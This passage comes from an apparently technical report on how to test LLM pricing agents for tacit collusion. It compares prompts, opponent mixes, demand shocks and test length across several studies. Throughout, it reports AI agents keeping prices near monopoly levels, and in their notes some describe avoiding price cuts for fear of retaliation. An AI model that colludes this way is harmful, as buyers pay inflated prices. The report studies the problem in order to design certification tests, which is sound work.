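Both designs used the wording of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt, which had raised prices most in the earlier experiment. With the same goal, prices were near the monopoly level in one design and competitive in the other. A variant of the second design with a more neutral prompt and a decision every 25 rounds also ended at 0.113.

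The payoffs help explain the difference. If both firms charge 0.36, each earns 130 per round. A firm that cuts its price by one step, to 0.347, takes the whole market and earns 247, while its rival earns nothing. An agent with the full record can see that the rival then cut its price too and both earned less. In their notes, these agents often argued that a profitable price cut would only lead the rival to charge less later, and sometimes rejected the cut for that reason.

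The agent with the table sees that 0.347 earned a lot and that 0.36 earned nothing whenever the rival was cheaper. The table barely shows the order of events and doesn't show how the rival responded. So the agent shifts probability towards lower prices, its copy does the same, and they undercut each other until almost no margin is left.

To check this account, Bichler and colleagues wrote a simple rule to imitate the version that decides every 25 rounds. The rule gives each price a score:

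score = recent profit at this price − b × recent failures to sell at this price − c × number of steps above the price used most often

The rule shifts probability towards prices with high scores, but it also keeps 55 to 60% of the weight on recently used prices. In the fit to the agent's decisions, b was close to zero and c was clearly positive, so the downward drift comes mainly from a reluctance to try prices above the usual one. When the rule replaced the agent in 70 simulated games, its final prices differed from the agent's by only 0.020 on average. The rule contains no model of the rival, so an agent of this kind can end up competing without reasoning about its competitor.

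The two designs differ in several ways, so this comparison alone can't show which difference matters. The researchers therefore returned to the usual market with logit demand and changed parts of the first design, separately and together, running each version five times. The last column below gives consumer surplus, the value buyers receive beyond what they pay.

| Change to the first design | Average price | Consumer surplus per round |
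|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 33.7 |
| Choose one of 21 permitted prices | 1.95 | 31.2 |
| Give probabilities for the 21 prices | 1.94 | 31.8 |
| Hide the rival's prices | 1.73 | 49.6 |
| Summarise the history | 1.71 | 50.7 |
| Summarise the history and hide the rival's prices | 1.61 | 59.2 |
| Same, with probabilities | 1.59 | 61.1 |
| Same, with probabilities and a decision every 50 rounds | 1.53 | 66.1 |
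| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 71.5 |

Most of the reduction in prices came from changing what the agent could see. Asking for a distribution instead of a single price did not lower prices. The agents' notes followed the same pattern. In the original design, 98% discussed the rival, and 96% still did when the agent gave probabilities. With a summarised history and hidden rival prices, only 3% to 6% did. Agents that saw the full details of only the last five rounds still priced around the monopoly level, so showing less history did not help by itself.

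Each version was run five times, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. When the researchers hid the rival's prices and changed nothing else, some runs ended with prices fairly close to the competitive level, but one ended with prices almost as high as under the original design. No version reached the competitive price on average. Hiding rival prices is not a dependable remedy, because prices stayed high when an agent without that information faced one built to the original design.

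Testers also have to record the agent's memory setting. In the market without a rival, Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agent found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it could keep its notes from round to round, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them. An agent tested without memory might look more competitive only because it is worse at finding profitable prices.

### Which prompts to test

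A tester can deal with this sensitivity by testing one fixed template, sampling from a family of prompts, or searching for the worst prompt that an ordinary firm might use.

Riemer and colleagues propose **a fixed template**. It is the cheapest option, and the test applies to exactly what the firm will use. But the template contains blanks that the software fills in every day, such as the product, its cost and the recent prices, so the certificate has to state which values are allowed. It should also state where each piece of text goes. For example, Fish and colleagues put the goal in the same message as the market data in their main GPT-4 runs, but in a separate system prompt in their GPT-5.2 runs.

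The experiments by Bichler and colleagues show that an agent's prices can change even when the wording of its prompt does not. If a software update adds a column with the rival's prices to the table that an agent receives, the agent may price quite differently under the same instructions. The update should therefore void the certificate, just as a new prompt would.

A fixed template is of little use when the deployer's staff or customers write their own instructions. The tester could instead collect real prompts, add paraphrases, and draw a random sample. The sample should consist of whole prompts, because the monitoring experiment showed that a sentence's effect can depend on the rest of the prompt. Bichler and colleagues recommend that certification tests also vary five settings: whether the agent sees rival prices, how its history is presented, whether it gives a price or a distribution,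 how often it decides, and how much it remembers. Two options for each setting make 32 configurations.

A small random sample of prompts can easily miss rare problems. If 5% of ordinary prompts lead to very high prices, the chance that a sample of 20 contains none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 prompts. With 20 runs of 300 rounds for each prompt and two agents per market, the test would need about 708,000 calls to the model. The tester could avoid most of these calls by giving each prompt a few runs first, then doing more runs only for prompts with worrying results.

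To **search for the worst ordinary prompt**, the tester starts with a few normal prompts, rewrites them, keeps the versions that produce the highest prices, and repeats. A second language model could do the rewriting. The work on agents' plans suggests beginning with phrases that make an agent cautious about price cuts.

It is hard to decide which instructions count as ordinary. The profit prompt clearly does, but an explicit order to collude clearly does not, since a firm that writes one has created the evidence that a court would look for. A workable rule might be to include any instruction that a firm with no wish to raise the market price could plausibly write, as judged by people who don't know the test results.

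#### Average or worst case

Once a tester has results for several prompts, there is still the question of how to combine them. One possibility is to average them, weighting each prompt by how often firms use it. Another is to count only the worst. Consider two invented agents and five ordinary prompts, each equally common:

| Prompt | Agent A: Δ | Agent B: Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise long-run profit | 0.05 | 0.35 |
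| Maximise profit and do nothing that harms it | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Increase sales while staying profitable | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Keep our prices attractive and profitable | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Sell the stock at a good margin | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | **0.22** | **0.35** |
| **Worst case** | **0.80** | **0.40** |

Agent A passes and agent B fails if the average must not exceed 0.25. The results reverse if the rule is instead that no single prompt may exceed 0.50, and neither limit is obviously unreasonable.

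The average is the better guide to total harm if the weights are right, but they may become wrong as firms' use of prompts changes. If half of all firms used the second prompt and the rest were split equally among the others, agent A's average would rise to 0.44.

There is some reason to expect such a shift, because in Fish and colleagues' experiment, pairs of agents with the profit prompt earned more than pairs with the sales prompt. A software vendor that supplies one template to many competing sellers, and judges it by their profits, could therefore settle on the more harmful wording without intending harm. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share custom versions of ChatGPT, already contained pricing assistants in 2024. A firm experimenting alone has less reason to choose the profit prompt, because an agent with the sales prompt earned more when it competed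 against one with the profit prompt.

Worst-case scoring does not depend on guesses about usage, but it is more sensitive to chance. In Riemer and colleagues' baseline, 20 runs gave a standard error of about 0.07 for Δ. Suppose a tester measures 20 prompts with the same standard error, and all of them have a true Δ of 0.20. The highest of the 20 results will be about 0.33 on average by chance alone, so the agent could fail a limit of 0.30 that it meets. To avoid this, the tester can use the first runs only to find the worst prompt, then run that prompt again and score only the new runs. Because the DeepSeek agents combined a low Δ with very high prices, the tester should search for the highest price as well as the highest Δ.

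If a firm controls its template and data feed, testing that exact configuration makes the most sense, and the firm doesn't need a combined score. Worst-case scoring is safer when a product's users write their own instructions, because the developer can't know which prompts will become popular. The developer could also restrict what users may write, leaving fewer prompts to search.

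## Choosing the opponents

An agent's results depend on who else is in the market, even when its configuration is fixed. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran DeepSeek's cheapest model in markets with four firms. When all four firms used it, their average Δ was 0.24. When two of the four used Google's Gemini instead, the remaining DeepSeek firms had a Δ of 0.87. A tester who ran the model only against copies of itself would not have seen the higher figure.

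### What each kind of opponent reveals

Self-play is the easiest test to arrange, because the tester needs no other firm's software. It is also realistic for a product that one vendor sells to many competitors. It shows whether the agent keeps prices high when it faces copies of itself, but not how it behaves against an unfamiliar rival.

Other vendors' models fill that gap, but the results date quickly because vendors replace their models every few months.

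Learning algorithms can represent older pricing software in the test, but their behavior depends on their stage of training. A Q-learning program that is still exploring charges erratic prices, while a frozen one keeps using the strategy it learned with another partner. The stranger test creates this mismatch on purpose. Bichler and colleagues found that algorithms learning only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle. In a test of a few thousand rounds, the agent therefore faces an algorithm that is still in early training unless the tester trains it beforehand.

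Scripted rivals follow a fixed rule, so the tester can calculate what a profit-seeking agent should do. Three simple scripts show different things in the usual two-firm market:

- **A rival that never reacts.** If it always charges the monopoly price of 1.925, the agent earns most by charging about 1.66. An agent that keeps matching 1.925 is giving up profit although it has no retaliation to fear.
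- **A rival that always matches the agent's last price.** Raising the price from 1.473 to 1.925 costs the agent about 10.5 in the first round, then earns it an extra 11.45 in every later round. Almost any agent that cares about the future should do it.
- **A rival that always undercuts the agent's last price.** This shows whether the agent follows the rival down, holds a high price and loses sales, or learns to exploit the rule.

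Bichler and colleagues tried similar scripts in their market with identical goods. One script raised its price by a step after each sale and lowered it by a step after each round without one. A language-model agent began copying this script's price in round 3, and both reached the highest permitted price by round 21. The agent took most of the profit against another script that undercut the last price.

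A high price against a scripted rival is weak evidence of a fault in the agent. No-regret algorithms earn, in the long run, at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that a rival that never reacts can collect a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue against any such algorithm, and that the algorithm earns a share too. The tester should therefore compare the agent's price with the most profitable reply to the script, not with the competitive price.

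### Pairs that differ in one respect

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues varied one difference between the sellers at a time. Most of their agents used a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and competed in the usual market with logit demand. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor of either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (myopic, giving no weight to future rounds). Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, which they counted as convergence.

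| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Rounds to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.801 | 22% | 195 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.472 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.619 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one does not | 1.576 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient agent and frozen Q-learning | 1.506 | 2% | Never |
| Patient agent and Q-learning that keeps learning | 1.583 | 8% | Never |
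| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.775 | 21% | 458 |

In theory, unequal patience lowers prices because a threat of future punishment works only on a seller that values future profit. A myopic seller undercuts anyway, so the patient one gains little by holding a high price. In a typical run, the patient agent settled at about 1.65 and the myopic one at 1.60. The theory gets the direction right but predicts fully competitive prices, which did not occur.

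For **unequal data**, the explanation is that a seller can't punish a price cut that it doesn't notice. If a rival notices a cut with probability ρ, a seller refrains from cutting only if its discount factor is at least

gain from undercutting / (gain from undercutting + ρ × loss per round of punishment)

With the usual market's gain of 7.4 and loss of 11.45, the required discount factor is 0.39 if the rival always notices a price cut, 0.56 if it notices half the time, and 0.87 if it notices one cut in ten. In a typical run, the agent without the rival's data held its price at 1.60 and did not respond when the better-informed agent tried 1.65. The better-informed agent then moved to 1.55 and stayed there.

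The Q-learning programs had first trained in pairs until their preferred prices stopped changing. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the language model tried to signal cooperation by keeping its price steady, but that a program trained by trial and error could not recognize the signal. The program's price kept fluctuating, and the language model responded by cutting its own. Because the prices never converged, the researchers reported the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last round, which probably exaggerates the difference between these two rows and the other pairs.

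**Unequal model size** barely changed the price, but it more than doubled the time to convergence. A proposed explanation is that one seller became the leader and the other the follower. In the first 344 rounds of one run, the larger model changed its price 48 times and the smaller one 83 times, until the smaller model learned to stay near the larger one's price. The larger model then settled at a slightly lower price, 1.75 against 1.80. At those prices, according to the demand formula, the larger model would earn about 34 per round and the smaller one about 30.

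### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but they measured all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Each extra seller lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price. Solving the demand formula for the actual number of sellers gives a different picture:

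| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 15% | 0.26 |

With three sellers, prices reached the monopoly level exactly. With five, prices never met the convergence rule, but even the lowest final price averaged 15% above the competitive level. The paper is therefore right that adding a fourth and fifth seller weakened the agents' ability to keep prices high, but five sellers were not enough to bring prices down to the competitive level. The paper attributes the weakening to growing uncertainty about what rivals will do. In their written reasoning, agents in the three-seller market were confident about matching each other at 2.00, those in the four-seller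 market were still testing prices, and those in the five-seller market worried about being undercut.

Other models respond differently to an extra seller. When Riemer and colleagues added a third copy of their small DeepSeek model and adjusted demand to keep the two benchmark prices roughly the same, Δ fell from 0.44 to 0.15. A tester can't assume that two-firm markets are the worst case, or that a result for two firms carries over to three.

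### Four vendors' models in one market

Lee took the cheapest model from each of four vendors in September 2026, which were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each ran with reasoning switched off or at the lowest setting. Each agent received a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and saw all four firms' prices for the previous 20 rounds. Lee ran each four-firm market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and averaged the results over the final 50 rounds. The competitive price in this market is 1.331 and the monopoly price is 2.054.

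| Firms in the market | Δ | Average Δ of the same-model markets | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
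| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

All three two-model markets with Gemini had a higher Δ than the average of the same-model markets. Lee traces this to Gemini's opening price. In every run, every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. Gemini's prices started and ended highest, so the whole market tended to settle at a higher level. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price settled at 3.00, and each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

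The opening price can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek opened at 2.74 on average, above Claude, and still ended much lower. In the early rounds, DeepSeek was more likely to respond to a price cut with another cut. Forcing Gemini to open at a lower price would test the opening-price explanation directly, but Lee did not try this. The evidence for each mixture is also weak. In the main test, none of the seven differences from the same-model average remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The result for Gemini with GPT changed sign between two batches of runs collected a day apart.

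The failure to settle is much clearer. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. The GPT agents kept moving towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals kept responding. The GPT agents' notes contained no profit calculations, so a test against GPT-5 nano at this setting partly measures how an agent copes with an aimless rival.

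The model that raised the price earned less than the one that undercut it. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a Δ of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. It lasted because, after round 30, a Gemini firm that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. Across the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Economists have long predicted that price leaders earn less than followers, because the leader keeps the price up and the followers sell more by charging slightly less.

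### Does diversity lower prices?

Keppo and colleagues conclude that most differences between agents make collusion fragile, and suggest that regulators encourage firms to use a variety of algorithms. Lee found no significant overall effect of mixing models, with Δ averaging 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the same-model markets (p = 0.38).

Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. The 10% for a patient and a myopic agent looks low beside the 22% for two patient agents, but that compares the mixed pair only with the more collusive of the two matched pairs. Lee compares each mixture with the average of its ingredients. Applying the same comparison to the patience experiment removes most of the effect. It even reverses the effect in GPT-5-mini, which Keppo and colleagues used as a check, with five runs per condition:

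| Model | Two patient agents | Two myopic agents | Midpoint | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters | 1.801 | 1.472 | 1.637 | 1.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.312 | 1.046 | 1.679 | 1.999 |

Replacing a patient agent with a myopic one lowered the price for buyers, seemingly because the myopic agent competes harder rather than because the two agents differ.

The GPT-5-mini results also depend on whether the test measures price or profit. Two patient agents charged far more than the monopoly price. If both charged exactly 2.312, Δ would be only 0.14, but if both charged the mixed pair's 1.999, it would be 0.96. Mixing the agents therefore lowered the price but probably brought the firms closer to the monopoly profit.

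The Q-learning experiment is better evidence that diversity itself can help. Pairs of Q-learning programs priced high in Calvano and colleagues' market, and so did pairs of language models in this experiment, but a Q-learning program paired with a language model stayed fairly close to the competitive price. Lee's market with one of each model also suggests that diversity can help. However, the most profitable of Lee's 11 markets combined two vendors' models, Gemini and Claude. A regulator therefore can't rely on a mixture of vendors to protect buyers, and a tester can't treat self-play as the worst case.

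### How many markets to run

With m models and n firms, the number of possible compositions is

(m + n − 1)! / (n! × (m − 1)!)

ignoring which firm uses which model. For four models and four firms this gives 35:

| Split of the four firms | Example | Compositions | Run by Lee | Share of markets if firms choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All Gemini | 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 3 and 1 | 3 Gemini, 1 Claude | 12 | 0 | 19% |
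| 2 and 2 | 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 6 | 6 | 14% |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 2 Gemini, 1 Claude, 1 GPT | 12 | 0 | 56% |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | One of each | 1 | 1 | 9% |

The last column assumes that each firm picks one of the four models independently and with equal probability. Lee's 11 compositions would then cover only a quarter of markets. They also leave out the case that matters most to a firm adopting a new agent, in which its three rivals all use the same established product.

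A tester interested in one agent can skip the markets that don't contain it, which leaves 20 of the 35. With Lee's 20 runs of 200 rounds, each composition takes 16,000 model calls, so the 20 compositions take 320,000. With ten models, 220 compositions contain the agent, and the total rises to about 3.5 million calls for a single prompt. As with prompts, the tester can do a few runs of each composition to find which ones need more.

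The number of firms using the agent under test also affects what the tester can detect. Riemer and colleagues adjusted their small DeepSeek model to be more or less collusive and measured how closely the market's Δ followed. The correlation was 0.93 when they adjusted one of two agents. It was only 0.49 when they adjusted one of three, which could be due to chance because they tried only seven settings. A collusive agent may therefore look harmless when only one firm uses it against several rivals. Additional tests with the agent in two or three of the firms would make its influence easier to see.

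### Weighting the opponents

As with prompts, the tester can average the results or count only the worst. A weighted average requires an estimate of how common each composition will be. If 40% of firms used Gemini and 20% used each of the other models, a randomly formed four-firm market would contain two Gemini and two Claude firms about 3.8% of the time (6 × 0.4² × 0.2²). But firms in the same industry often buy the same specialised software, so self-play deserves more weight than this calculation gives it. A tester could also base the weights on which agents profit-seeking firms would adopt.

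The next table compares the average with the worst case for the five markets that Lee ran with each model, giving each market equal weight in the average:

| Model | Average Δ | Highest Δ | Average price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Claude | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.70 | 2.08 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.57 | 1.82 |
| GPT | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1.84 | 2.62 |

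If the test required every composition to stay at or below a Δ of 0.50, only GPT would pass, even though it produced the highest price. Gemini and Claude would look equally bad because both would be judged on the market they shared, and DeepSeek would fail because of its market with Gemini. Averages separate the models better, but they could hide a serious problem in an industry where a bad combination is common.

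The worst case also has to exclude contrived opponents. A script that matches every price would lead almost any capable agent to the monopoly price, so almost none would pass. A reasonable compromise is to use the weighted average for the main result and set a looser limit for any mix of agents that firms are known to use. Scripted rivals would then help explain a result but not count towards the score.

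### Which agent should fail?

A certificate applies to one agent, but a market's result depends on all the agents in it. Lee points out that liability for leading prices up would fall on the firm that gained least, while liability for gaining the most would fall on a follower that never raised its price.

A tester can separate the agents' contributions by replacing the agent under test and keeping the opponents the same. Lee's markets allow a rough version of this comparison, and by this measure Gemini should fail and DeepSeek should pass. Replacing two of the four DeepSeek firms with Gemini raised the average price from 1.51 to 1.82, and replacing two of the four Claude firms with Gemini raised it from 1.91 to 2.08. Replacing two firms with DeepSeek lowered the price from 2.29 to 1.82 in the all-Gemini market and from 1.91 to 1.56 in the all-Claude market.

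But DeepSeek also helped keep prices up in the market it shared with Gemini. At the average prices in that market, a DeepSeek firm that cut its price from 1.79 to about 1.51 would have earned roughly 30% more in that round, and buyers would have paid less. A patient firm might avoid such a cut because it expects rivals to retaliate, and human managers may lawfully follow a price leader for that reason.

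A tester doesn't have to blame a single agent, because refusing a certificate is not a finding of guilt. Two scripted rivals that never react can check for the two problems separately. Against a rival fixed at the competitive price, an agent should stay near that price, and one that keeps charging much more may pull up prices in a real market as Gemini did. Against a rival fixed at the monopoly price, the agent should undercut, because the rival won't retaliate. An agent that still stays just below the monopoly price is likely to be a follower that doesn't compete away another seller's high price.

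## Demand shocks, cost differences and the length of the test

In most of the markets described so far, demand and costs stay constant. In real markets they change, and economists have long argued that such changes can break up tacit collusion. An agent's prices in a stable market may therefore be a poor guide to its prices when demand and costs vary, so the tester has to decide how much variation to include.

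### How shocks can bring prices down

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) model firms that collude by restricting output. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it has trouble telling whether a low price means that a rival has cheated by producing more or that demand has fallen. If the firms ignored low prices, any of them could cheat without risk. They therefore respond to any price below a certain threshold by competing for several rounds, and then restrict output again. With a suitable threshold, cheating is unprofitable and no firm does it. Price wars still happen, because a large enough fall in demand pushes the price below the threshold.

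The same confusion can arise in a market test if agents see only their own sales. In the usual two-firm market at the monopoly price, a rival's best undercut reduces a firm's sales from 36.5 units to 21.6. A rise in a₀, the appeal of buying nothing, from 0 to 0.32 has the same effect. Low prices in a noisy test may therefore be the result of a price war that will soon end, and a tester who measures only the last 50 rounds could be measuring prices during one.

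Booms can also bring prices down. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, found that firms often have more reason to undercut when demand is high. Under a trigger strategy, a firm keeps to the high price if

gain from undercutting now ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × loss in each later round

In the usual market the gain is 7.4 and the loss 11.45. With a discount factor δ of 0.5, the right-hand side is 11.45, which exceeds the gain, so the monopoly price holds. If a boom doubles the number of customers for one round, the gain rises to 14.8 while the later losses stay the same, so undercutting pays. The firms can avoid this by charging less during the boom, which reduces the gain from undercutting. If the boom were permanent, the later losses would double too and the monopoly price would hold again. When firms are more patient, it takes a larger boom to make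 undercutting pay. With the δ of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues gave their programs, a one-round boom would have to bring about 29 times the normal number of customers.

Rotemberg and Saloner cite the American railroads of the 1880s and the car industry of the 1950s as consistent with their theory. But *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, though prices in high-margin industries did move against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as the theory predicts. A tester therefore can't assume that shocks will push prices in a particular direction.

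### What a test should vary

The theory suggests varying the size and duration of demand shocks, and what the agents can see. A shock can hide a price cut only if it changes sales by about as much as the cut would, and if the agents can't see each other's prices. A good set of tests would include large shocks with hidden rival prices, and both brief and lasting booms.

Cost changes move the benchmarks, so the tester has to recalculate them each time. If both firms' unit cost rises from 1 to 1.2, the competitive price rises from 1.473 to 1.650. Two agents that charge 1.65 throughout are well above the competitive price before the increase and at it afterwards. Raising costs and later lowering them again would show whether prices fall as readily as they rise.

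The same applies when a firm enters or leaves, because each extra seller lowers the competitive price. A new firm also has no history with the other two and may not follow the pattern they have settled into. A tester could add a firm halfway through a run and remove it later. The language-model experiments by Fish, Riemer, Lee and their colleagues kept the same firms throughout, so they provide no evidence about entry or exit.

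### Experiments with noise and unequal firms

Fish and colleagues repeated their main GPT-4 experiment with random demand. In each round, a₀ was −0.05, 0 or 0.05 with equal probability, and the prompt warned that the same price might earn different profits on different days. They ran 21 markets with each of their two prompts. Prices and profits were again above competitive levels, and the profit prompt again led to higher prices than the sales prompt.

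At the monopoly price, these shocks change a firm's sales by less than 6%, while a rival's best undercut reduces its sales by 41%. Even if the agents had not seen each other's prices, the shocks could have hidden a price cut of at most about four cents.

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues used much larger shocks with their small DeepSeek model. In one set of runs, they changed each firm's demand separately and at random in every round. In another, they made the demand noise depend on time.

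| Noise in demand | Δ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.58 |
| Separate for each firm, 15% | 0.48 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| Separate for each firm, 35% | 0.45 | 0.29 to 0.62 |
| Separate for each firm, 50% | 0.46 | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Time-dependent, low | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.68 |
| Time-dependent, moderate | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.68 |
| Time-dependent, very high | 0.55 | 0.21 to 0.89 |

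Riemer and colleagues conclude that noise does not prevent collusion and, if anything, makes it worse. The data support the first claim better than the second. Every confidence interval contains the noise-free result, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall in Δ of about 0.18 to a rise of 0.22 between no noise and 50% noise.

Shocks of 50% are large enough to hide a competitor's price cut, but these agents saw their competitor's price in every round, so neither experiment tested Green and Porter's mechanism. Both show that random profits alone do not make language models compete. Lee cites earlier research in which Q-learning programs kept prices high even without seeing everything their rivals did.

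Fish and colleagues also made the firms unequal by raising the quality of one product from 2 to 2.75. In 12 runs with each prompt, both firms' prices and profits were still above competitive levels. The firm with the better product charged and earned more.

Unequal firms complicate the scoring. Solving the demand formula for these qualities gives the following benchmarks:

| | Competitive price | Competitive profit | Monopoly price | Profit at monopoly prices |
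|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 2 | 1.34 | 9.4 | 2.38 | 5.4 |
| Quality 2.75 | 1.86 | 60.5 | 2.38 | 108.0 |
| Both firms | | 69.9 | | 113.4 |

A price of 1.70 would be far above the competitive level for the weaker firm and below it for the stronger one. A single owner of both products would sell very little of the weaker one, so the weaker firm earns less at the monopoly prices than under competition. It would have no reason to accept those prices unless the other firm paid it to. Both firms gained in the experiment, so the agents must have found a different arrangement. A Δ calculated for the weaker firm alone would be misleading, because its profit falls between the two benchmarks. The tester should calculate Δ from total profit and compare each firm's price with its own competitive price.

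Cost differences may matter more when firms can choose which strategy to deploy. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) found that unequal costs substantially reduced collusion among Q-learning programs when firms had this choice.

### Eighteen electricity markets

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) varies conditions more systematically. It simulates four power generators on a grid with seven locations. In each round, a learning program for each generator offers blocks of electricity at prices it chooses. The grid operator accepts the cheapest combination of offers that meets demand without overloading a line, and prices can differ between locations when lines are full. Each program receives its own generator's output and profit and the price at every location, but not the other generators' offers.

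The researchers used a full factorial design, which combines every setting of each factor with every setting of the others:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Transmission lines | Limited capacity; unlimited capacity |
| Total demand | 66, 85 or 96 MW, with 157 MW of generating capacity |
| Costs of the four generators (€ per MWh) | 20, 20, 20, 20; or 20, 20, 30, 10; or 20, 20, 40, 1 |

This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 markets. The programs trained for 100,000 rounds in each, and the researchers measured the last 10,000. Demand and costs stayed fixed within each market, so the study covers different conditions but not shocks.

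With unlimited lines, prices were modestly above what they would have been if every generator had offered at cost, and the markups showed no clear pattern across demand and costs. With limited lines, the markups were much larger, and they grew with demand and shrank as the generators' costs became more unequal. A tester who started from unlimited lines and changed one factor at a time could have concluded that demand and costs hardly matter.

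Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then studied three markets more closely. They chose markets with stable prices, offers that were not just at the highest level allowed, and at least one generator that could gain in the short run by changing its offer. All three had transmission lines with limited capacity. They first forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit. In the two markets with low demand, rivals made cheaper offers for a while before returning to their old ones, so the deviating generator lost money. In the third market, with medium demand, rivals barely reacted and the generator kept its gain.

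Next, the researchers retrained the programs with almost no memory or concern for future profit. The retaliation disappeared in the low-demand markets, but offers did not consistently fall. In a further simulation, the generators took turns choosing their most profitable offers. In the low-demand markets, this led to lower profits after a brief gain. The researchers concluded that tacit collusion probably contributed to the high prices in those two markets, along with grid limits. They attributed the third market's high prices to the grid alone. When a line is full, customers behind it must buy from a local generator almost regardless of its price.

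A test for a certificate would have to select markets differently. Markups were largest where demand was high and costs were similar, but none of the three chosen markets had either feature. Leaving out markets where agents offer at the upper limit makes sense in a study of retaliation, but those markets may be the worst for buyers. The benchmark also differs from the competitive price used in most pricing experiments. A generator may be able to charge more than its cost even in a one-round Nash equilibrium, so part of each markup may not be supracompetitive by that standard.

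As with prompts and opponents, screening first saves money. With two language-model agents and 300 rounds per run, running all 18 conditions 20 times would take 216,000 calls to the model. Running each condition five times, then doing 20 new runs of the three most worrying, would take 90,000.

### How patient the firms must be

The length of a test matters because tacit collusion depends on the future. Let C be a firm's profit per round when all firms collude, D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and N its profit when all compete. Under a permanent trigger strategy, colluding is worth C/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good if

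δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

For the four-firm market, Lee reports profits of 0.20 from colluding, 0.34 from undercutting and 0.08 from competing, leaving out the factor of 100 in demand. The required discount factor is therefore 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. But the 0.34 is the profit from undercutting to a price of 1.50. The most profitable undercut is to about 1.605 and earns 0.355, which raises the required discount factor to 0.56. With two firms, the required discount factor is 0.39, so firms must be more patient to sustain collusion in the larger market.

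A firm that changes its price every 15 minutes easily meets both requirements. Even if it discounts future profit at 10% a year, its δ from one round to the next is about 0.999997. A δ of 0.56 would make sense only if the market had a 44% chance of closing after every round.

The required δ is higher when rivals react slowly. If rivals take k rounds to respond, a firm that undercuts collects D for k rounds, so δᵏ rather than δ must reach 0.56. For rivals that revise prices only every 50 rounds, δ must be about 0.99, which is still far below 0.999997. Impatience will therefore rarely prevent tacit collusion in fast markets. This calculation shows that high prices can last, but it doesn't show that agents will reach them.

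### Known and unknown endings

In theory, a known last round makes collusion impossible. Suppose all firms know the market will close after round 300. In round 300 they have no future profits to protect, so each firm charges the competitive price. In round 299, nothing a firm does can change what happens in round 300, so it charges the competitive price then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

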